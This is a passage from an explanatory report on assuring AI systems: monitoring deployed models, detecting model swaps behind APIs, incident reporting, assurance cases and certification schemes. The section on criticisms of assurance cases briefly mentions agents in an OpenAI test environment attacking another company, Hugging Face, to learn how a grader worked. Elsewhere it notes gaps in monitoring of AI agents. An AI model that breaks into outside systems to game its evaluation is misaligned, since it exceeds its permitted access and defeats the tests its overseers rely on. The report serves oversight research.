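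If the hospital investigates whenever the total reaches 5, it will detect the higher miss rate after roughly 45 cases on average, and false alarms will be a few thousand cases apart. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms but let a failing alert run longer.

Monitoring is harder in real hospitals, because they have to estimate how well the system worked at the start, and doctors' trust in it changes with experience. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) designed a CUSUM test whose alarm limit adjusts to these conditions while keeping the chance of a false alarm at a chosen level. They tried it on a tool that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The test raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the tool unchanged, but the tool stayed well calibrated when they kept retraining it on data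 from new patients.

### When acting on an alert changes the outcome

Recorded outcomes can mislead even when they are available on time, because people act on a system's predictions and change what happens. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would go into septic shock under ordinary care. Doctors give all 100 antibiotics early and prevent 30 of those cases. The records show 20 cases among 100 alerts, so the alert appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 50%. An analyst relying only on these records might recommend switching off the alert, even though it helped doctors prevent 30 cases of septic shock.

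Feng and colleagues describe TREWS, a real system that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often, and that reduced deaths in hospital. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same difficulty with tools that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. If clinicians trust the prediction, they give high-risk patients more follow-up care, which may keep them at home and make the prediction appear wrong.

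An analyst can look only at patients who received no extra treatment, since the alert didn't change their outcomes. These are mostly patients with low predicted risk, so the tool's overall error rate among them can differ greatly from its rate among all patients. Feng and colleagues show that an analyst can still compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time. For example, if 10% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 10% used to develop the condition and 20% do now, the tool has probably become less accurate.

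This comparison assumes either that the recorded information accounts for why doctors treated some patients and not others, or that any bias from unrecorded reasons stays constant over time. A new blood test that isn't in the data could violate both assumptions. And if doctors treat everyone above a certain score, there are no untreated high-risk patients left to compare.

Pausing the treatment or assigning it at random removes the need for these assumptions. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that a pause can leave the treatment team with nothing to do. In a randomised trial, the untreated group gives an unbiased measure of the tool's accuracy, but analysts usually discard the data from the treated group. Chen and colleagues developed a way to reweight that data to resemble what would have happened without treatment.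 In their experiments, this helped them choose the best of several models more often.

A hospital could randomise follow-up phone calls without much controversy, but withholding sepsis treatment at random would be much harder to justify. *Designing monitoring strategies* mentions another aim of monitoring besides estimating accuracy, which is to expose as few people as possible to a faulty model. A hospital with this aim may accept a less precise estimate so that it can treat everyone. It can also test whether predictions influence outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes an experiment that does this and a way to repeat it as part of monitoring.

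### Who has the data?

No single party usually has everything that good monitoring requires.

| | What it can usually see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Requests and outputs from its own service; its own updates | What later happened to patients or applicants |
| Deployer | Outcomes for the people it serves | Details of the vendor's updates; other customers' failures |
| Outsider | Replies to its own requests | Real users' requests and outcomes |

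The vendor and the deployer could combine their data, but Rao and colleagues found several obstacles. Logs may contain personal data that a vendor can't legally share without consent, and a vendor may have promised business customers not to share their data. Employees sometimes use AI on personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor. If a model is free to download, its developer may have no record of how people use it and can't withdraw it.

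A contract can remove some of these obstacles. For the sepsis alert, the vendor could promise to announce every update, and the hospital could promise to send monthly counts of confirmed and missed cases, without patient names. Without such an agreement, the hospital may notice that accuracy has dropped but not know that the vendor changed the model the week before.

Having data on a system doesn't guarantee good monitoring. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI said it had since extended monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

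### Checking a service from outside

Outsiders can't see outcomes, but they can test whether a service still gives the same kind of replies. Many companies offer models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests. The company that runs the API may not have made the model, and it may save money by running a compressed copy.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) published an early method for checking whether a service's replies differ from those of a trusted copy of the model. In a typical test, they sent 25 prompts to each source, an average of ten times per prompt. They lined up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counted the positions where the text matched. If replies from the same source match each other noticeably more than they match replies from the other source, the two sources probably differ. To find out whether chance could explain the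 gap, a tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and measure the gap each time.

In simulations, the test detected compressed models and other alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 versions of Meta's Llama models from nine companies, and each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven versions gave replies that differed from those of the model Meta had released. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as an entirely different model did.

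A difference doesn't always mean worse answers. On coding problems, its size was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy. The study disclosed a possible conflict of interest. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of that company's services passed. None of the companies knew about the work before publication.

A service may change after it passes a test, and by one estimate, running this kind of test every hour on a single service would cost $146 a year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut that to 14 cents by sending the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities that the model assigns to the first piece of its reply. Almost any change to a model shifts these probabilities slightly. The main limitation is that only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace provide these probabilities.

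They checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models that anyone can download, which users might expect to be the most stable. None were in OpenAI's 19 services. The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. The method shows that something probably changed, but not what changed or whether users were worse off.

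*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that works without the probabilities. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. A tiny change to the model can make one of those words stop appearing. The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Customers who read the notice would have known about the switch, but their software would have kept running as before.

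Resellers are a more serious concern. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow" APIs, which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the replies come from. They identified 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Of the 24 models they tested from three of the services, 11 failed an identity check. On questions from medical exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check is evidence, but not proof, that the reseller substituted another model, and that a pass doesn't show that the service will stay the same.

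Newer papers report very high accuracy in detecting when a service has substituted a different model. *KBF* (2026) detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services, though with only 16 services the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder case of a service that swaps the model for only some requests. With a few hundred requests, its method detected a service that swapped the model 10% of the time, and it stayed within its false alarm limit on all 26 honest services. For AI agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses, because small changes to a prompt alter the model's wording much more often than its choice of tool.

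A dishonest company could recognise these probes and answer them with the genuine model. Testers would make this harder by changing their prompts and using ordinary accounts. None of the methods measures accuracy or safety, so a detected change is best treated as a reason to rerun the tests that supported the original claim.

### What Anthropic's monitoring missed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* later traced the complaints to three bugs. It shows in unusual detail how a vendor with full access to its own system can take weeks to notice a fault.

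The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong kind of server. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word.

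Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it tried each change on a small group first. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on "noisy" tests. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed unrelated.

A fault that affects few requests can be hard to detect from the average success rate. Suppose, using invented success rates, that the model normally completes 90% of test tasks, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall rate falls by 0.24 percentage points. Anthropic would have needed about 250,000 tests before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If 16% are affected, the rate falls by 4.8 points, and about 740 tests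 in each period would be enough. But these tests would have had to run on the live service during the bad hours, through the same servers as customers' requests.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the replies people were complaining about. A vendor that relaxed such rules to find bugs faster would weaken its users' privacy.

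Anthropic's earlier public notice was much less informative than this account. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a greater impact from 29 August. That was accurate for most of the month, but customers couldn't have learned from it that the peak was 16%.

Anthropic says it has since developed more sensitive tests and will run them continuously on its live systems. It also asks users to keep reporting problems, because their reports helped isolate the bugs. It denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't confirm the whole account, although a company trying to look good would have had little reason to publish it in such detail.

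### Incident reports

User complaints are one form of incident report. Databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker collect more serious ones from across the industry. Rao and colleagues found that each database uses its own criteria and that even the term "AI incident" lacks a clear definition. Totals from different databases therefore can't be compared directly. Workshop participants also complained that the databases depend heavily on news coverage.

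Some reports are compulsory. In the US, medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA when a product may have caused a death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These duties make it riskier to keep quiet, but a company can only report harm that it has learned about and connected to its product.

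That connection is easy to miss with AI. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has broken, but when a sepsis alert fails to fire, the nurse sees only a patient getting worse, which also happens without any software failure. A rejected job applicant may not know that a tool was involved, as in New York, where the city received two complaints in two years. Rao and colleagues add that people may not report a problem if reporting takes too much work, and that companies have few incentives to reveal their own failures. Some harms are also too small for any one person to notice. A hiring tool that slightly lowers the scores of thousands of older applicants might never be reported.

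A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single report, because the manufacturer or a regulator has decided that the product needs correcting. But the absence of a recall may mean only that nobody has investigated.

Even a complete list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate unless someone also knows how often people used the system, so a count alone can be misleading.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
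|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 12 | 3 |
| Uses | 1,200,000 | 30,000 |
| Reports per million uses | 10 | 100 |
| Share of failures that people report | 50% | 5% |
| Actual failures per million uses | 20 | 2,000 |

Tool A has four times as many reports, but Tool B fails 100 times as often. Usually only the first row is public. The vendor may know the second, and the fourth is usually a guess. Waymo's crash record can be used to calculate a crash rate because the company publishes its mileage and serious crashes are hard to overlook. For most AI products, a rise in reports could mean more failures, more users or an easier reporting form.

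Incident reports are still useful for finding kinds of failure that no test covered. One well-documented case can disprove a claim such as "this chatbot never reveals private data", and testers can use a group of similar cases to decide where to look next.

Researchers can also report a flaw before it hurts anyone. Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security weaknesses, but participants in NIST's workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour when it wasn't a conventional security problem. In a 2025 paper, Longpre and colleagues found no central body to receive such reports and no shared system for acting on serious flaws. They proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to send each report to every company it concerns.

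The last proposal matters because many products use the same few models. A prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may work on dozens of others, and their vendors can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. Sharing reports is also risky, because details that help one company fix a flaw could help an attacker use it against another.

The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of safety, because it depends on how many people look for flaws and how the vendor treats them. A vendor that pays researchers and publishes every result may have more reported flaws than one that threatens to sue them. Buyers can learn more by asking how quickly the vendor fixed each flaw and whether anyone outside the company has confirmed that the fix works.

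## How can different kinds of evidence be combined into one claim?

A bank may have a completed questionnaire, an audit report and several months of monitoring data for a hiring tool it has bought. Each has gaps, and collecting them doesn't show whether one covers the gaps in another. Engineers in aerospace, railways, car-making and healthcare handle this problem with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it and records the doubts.

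### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case breaks a top claim into sub-claims that should together be enough to establish it. Each sub-claim rests on evidence or on further sub-claims. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that the lower claims serve as evidence for the higher ones. The case also lists its assumptions and any doubts, known as "defeaters", about the claims, the evidence or the reasoning.

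*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes what goes wrong when claims, evidence or the argument connecting them is missing. Claims without evidence have no basis, and evidence without claims comes from unfocused testing. The paper's main concern is cases that have both claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them, because these look like assurance although nobody has examined the reasoning. For example, a vendor that sends test reports with the sentence "our tool is fair" leaves the buyer to work out how the reports support that claim.

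### A short case for the hiring tool

Suppose the bank wants to support this claim: "Version 3.2 of the tool, with our current cutoff, selects women who apply for branch jobs at no less than 0.8 times the rate of men." The figures below are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank is running the version that the auditor tested | Questionnaire: the vendor states that the bank's account uses version 3.2 | The vendor tracks its versions accurately | Nobody outside the vendor has checked |
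| That version meets the limit on the bank's past applicants | Audit: the tool selected 600 of 2,000 men and 546 of 2,000 women, a ratio of 0.91 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.00) | Past applicants resemble current ones | The audit left out applicants who didn't state their sex |
| The tool still meets the limit in use | Monitoring: in six months it selected 120 of 400 men and 106 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.71 to 1.10) | The bank's logs are complete | The sample is too small to rule out a ratio below 0.8 |

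The first step is the weakest. The audit is the best evidence in the case, but it is relevant only if the bank runs the audited version, and the bank has only the vendor's assurance that it does. The monitoring can't make up for this, because its result is compatible with a ratio as low as 0.71. At the current rate of applications, the bank would need about a year and a half of data to rule out a ratio below 0.8, and that would be enough only if the measured ratio settled near 0.91. A quicker fix is to rerun a few hundred of the audit's applications through the bank's own account and compare the results with the audit's.

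### Why evidence does not simply add up

Suppose two tests each catch 90% of defective systems. If their errors are independent, the second test misses 10% of the systems that the first one missed, so 1% of defective systems pass both. If the tests miss exactly the same systems, the second test adds nothing and 10% pass both.

Most pairs of tests fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the two tests' misses, the share of defective systems that pass both is:

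0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

A correlation of 0.3 therefore gives 3.7%, almost four times the figure for independent tests.

Adding more tests of the same kind may not help much. Suppose 5% of defective systems have a fault that this kind of test can't detect, and the tests' other misses are independent. Two tests that each catch 90% of defective systems will together miss about 5.3%, and adding a third will reduce that only to 5.0%. Three fully independent tests with the same 90% catch rate would together miss 0.1%.

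Dependence between the tests also changes what a buyer should believe about a system that passes both. If 20% of the systems on the market are defective and sound systems always pass, a system that passes both tests has about a 0.25% chance of being defective when the tests are independent, and about a 2.4% chance when they miss the same defective systems.

Questionnaires, audits and monitoring can all miss the same problem. Suppose the hiring tool discards applications with long career breaks before it logs them, and most of those applications come from women. The vendor's own test, the auditor's sample and the bank's monitoring would all use the same logs, so all three would miss the discarded applications. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and similar systems, warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the pieces depend on each other,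 could fail for the same reason, or are valid under different conditions. Researchers can measure dependence by running several tests on systems with known faults. Without such data, a cautious buyer should use the 10% figure rather than the 1%.

The arithmetic is different when all the sub-claims must be true. If the bank is 90% confident in each of its three sub-claims, and they are independent, its confidence in the top claim should be about 73%. Depending on how the sub-claims are related, it could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. A case built from claims about components also needs a separate claim about how they work together, because components that work well separately may not work well together. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still enable harm when other software uses it in a long chain of steps.

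### Three criticisms of assurance cases

The oldest criticism is confirmation bias. The person who writes the case usually wants to show that the system is acceptable, so they look for supporting evidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

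Defenders reply that a case should record doubts, preferably raised by someone who didn't write the case. But a writer can pad a case with doubts that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls these "confidence-inflating" and proposes recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. An explanation is most important when the writer dismisses a doubt, because it lets a reviewer check the reasoning. In the bank's case, the doubt that the logs may leave out some applicants is harder to answer, and more useful, than the doubt that the auditor may have added up wrongly.

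The second criticism is false precision. Some methods calculate a number for confidence in the top claim, but the result can depend on how many sub-claims the writer divides the argument into. Three independent sub-claims at 95% confidence each give 86% for the top claim, while 20 give 36%, even if both versions describe the same evidence. *Defeater Cards* also warns that people can manipulate such numbers to create an illusion of rigour.

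One response is to use numbers only for what someone has measured and words for the rest. This also has a drawback, because according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a doubt in a purely qualitative method either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. But the missing data on applicants' sex weakens the bank's second sub-claim without refuting it.

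The third criticism is that a case covers only the hazards people have thought of. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, someone writing a case for OpenAI's test environment might have argued that the agents couldn't reach the answers, but probably wouldn't have considered that the agents might attack another company to learn how the grader worked.

AI can help widen the search for hazards. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) analyses 171 AI-generated doubts about two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The cases contain 317 and 506 elements, so checking them by hand is a lot of work. Reviewers scored the components of each doubt from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable). These scores measure how well the AI expressed its doubts, not whether it found hazards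 that the engineers had missed. Incident reports and monitoring can also bring new hazards into a case, provided someone keeps revising it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants use two standard degrees of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to give a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts are fairly presented. Their opinion gives a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. For limited assurance, they do less work, mostly asking questions and looking for anomalies, and report only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong.

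An auditor of the hiring tool could give limited or reasonable assurance. A limited conclusion might be, "We read the vendor's report and interviewed its staff, and nothing we found suggests that the impact ratio is wrong." A reasonable one might be, "We recalculated the ratio from the applicant records, and in our opinion it is correct." The first statement could be true even if the ratio is badly wrong, because the auditor did not check the records. Brundage and colleagues, who call the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels "limited", argue that the right level of assurance depends partly on the cost of the audit and the consequences of an error.

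Accountants also sell a service called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out specified checks and report what they found without giving an overall opinion. The accounting firm Sensiba offers this service for AI on its page *AI Accuracy*. The buyer gets facts from an independent source but has to decide whether the checks were the right ones.

### When a finding should lapse

The bank's audit covered version 3.2, one cutoff and one kind of job. Its report should therefore state that the finding lapses if the vendor changes the model, or if the bank changes the cutoff or uses the tool for other jobs. A reader could then tell when the finding no longer applies. In an assurance case, the reader can also trace which higher claims lose their support.

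Brundage and colleagues note that giving a system a new tool, relaxing a filter or routing some users to a different model can change its risk considerably, even without a new version of the main model. They suggest that companies tell auditors about such changes in advance.

Deciding which changes are large enough to invalidate a finding is difficult. Aviation organisations must apply to amend their certificate when a change means that they no longer meet its requirements, but Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on what should trigger a new assessment of an AI system. If every small update invalidated a finding, vendors that update weekly would never have a valid one, but if only major releases counted, small changes could add up to a different product without triggering a new audit. One compromise is to rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and repeat the full audit only if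 the results change by more than a stated amount. The auditor would have to keep those tests secret, or the vendor could tune its updates to pass them.

An expiry date is simpler but less precise, because the system may change long before that date or not at all.

### What the common certificates attest

Vendors often answer questions about trustworthiness by naming a certificate. The four common schemes for AI products cover different things.

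| Scheme | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI, such as its policies, responsibilities and risk reviews | How often any particular product fails |
| SOC 2 | Controls over an organisation's information systems | Whether an AI product's outputs are accurate or fair |
| STAR for AI | At the first level, the vendor's own answers to the AI-CAIQ questionnaire; a higher level adds outside certification | At the first level, whether the answers are true |
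| AIUC-1 | A specific AI system, including its controls and its behaviour in adversarial tests | How often it fails in ordinary use at a particular customer |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for a management system. A vendor could review risks through a well-run process and still sell an inaccurate hiring tool.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and results in an accountant's report rather than a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), the auditor examined the evaluation group's description of its own testing platform and the design of its controls as of 1 August 2025. Sensiba notes that SOC reports focus on IT controls and are not meant to validate an AI system's accuracy or check it for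 bias. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

STAR is the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. A listing can include other schemes, so a buyer has to read it to find out who checked what. For example, the *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a company that sells AI for coaching salespeople, includes AIUC-1.

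AIUC-1 comes closest to testing a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents. According to Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against the standard, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with quarterly tests of the agent's behaviour. Quarterly testing is much better than a single test, but an update released the day after a test could go untested for nearly three months.

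In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 covers the organisation's controls and AIUC-1 adds tests of how the agent behaves.

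When a company holds several certificates, they are not independent pieces of evidence. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI to audit firms, announced that it had added AIUC-1 to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report. AIUC-1 draws on ISO/IEC 42001, so assessors may read some of the same policies for both. AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard and also carries out technical evaluations alongside Schellman's audits, and certification can give a vendor access to insurance. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to test strictly, but lenient testing could bring in more certified customers.

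### Do certified systems fail less often?

No published study appears to compare the failures of certified AI systems with those of similar uncertified ones. Vendors instead report how much testing they did. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even if the agents passed all 417 tests in a category and the tests were independent, the true failure rate on such tests could be as high as 0.7%. Because the tests are adversarial, that figure also doesn't measure the failure rate among ordinary customers.

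BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a certification firm's sales page, says the certificate helps organisations demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use. That phrase doesn't specify how often the agents fail, so a buyer would still need to ask for the failure rates and decide whether they are acceptable.

Research on assurance methods has mostly examined their design. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, compared 13 frameworks for auditing AI and found that they relied on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that AI agents need. The researchers rated their own framework "posture-ready" on a benchmark they had designed. The benchmark measures whether a framework could support continuous checks, so a framework could score well without preventing any failures.

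A useful study would be large. If 4% of uncertified vendors have a serious failure each year and certification halves that rate, researchers would need about 1,140 vendors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. They would also have to account for the possibility that careful vendors are more likely to seek a certificate. Insurers may be able to run such a study first, since they could match certificates to claims, as Marsh McLennan did with answers about cybersecurity.

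### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, have published a method for third-party assurance together with an early test of it. The method has four parts:

- a responsibility matrix, which sets out who should do what at each stage, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring
- an interview protocol, with questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects
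- a maturity matrix, which grades the process and the outcome at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a report template, which includes recommendations and an overall grade

The lowest of the four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", and the other three range from failing to meet baseline expectations to meeting best practice. Ranking inadequate access lowest is good because a vendor that withholds its records can't get a neutral result.

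The researchers tried the method on two real systems. They interviewed four employees about a tool that tagged business documents at a large company, and learned that managers had pushed for the project because they wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. They also interviewed seven people about a tool that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of them, a user of the tool, wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. A questionnaire about encryption and access controls would not have revealed either problem.

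Six experts interviewed about the method mostly found it comprehensive and easy to learn. They disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes using it, and one could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Kim and colleagues used the interviews about the tagging tool to design the maturity matrix and then applied the matrix to the same tool, so that pilot was not an independent test. The company had already withdrawn the tool. The researchers did not collect the system's data, performance results or documentation in either pilot, so they barely tested the half of the method that grades outcomes. The experts came from the researchers' professional networks and referrals, and they judged the method after a ten-minute presentation. PwC, which sells assurance services, provided part of the funding.

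Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and do not claim that the method causes systems to improve. They say a true test would be a randomised study over several years. Some organisations would use the method and act on its recommendations, others would keep their existing practices, and researchers would compare how the systems in each group turned out.
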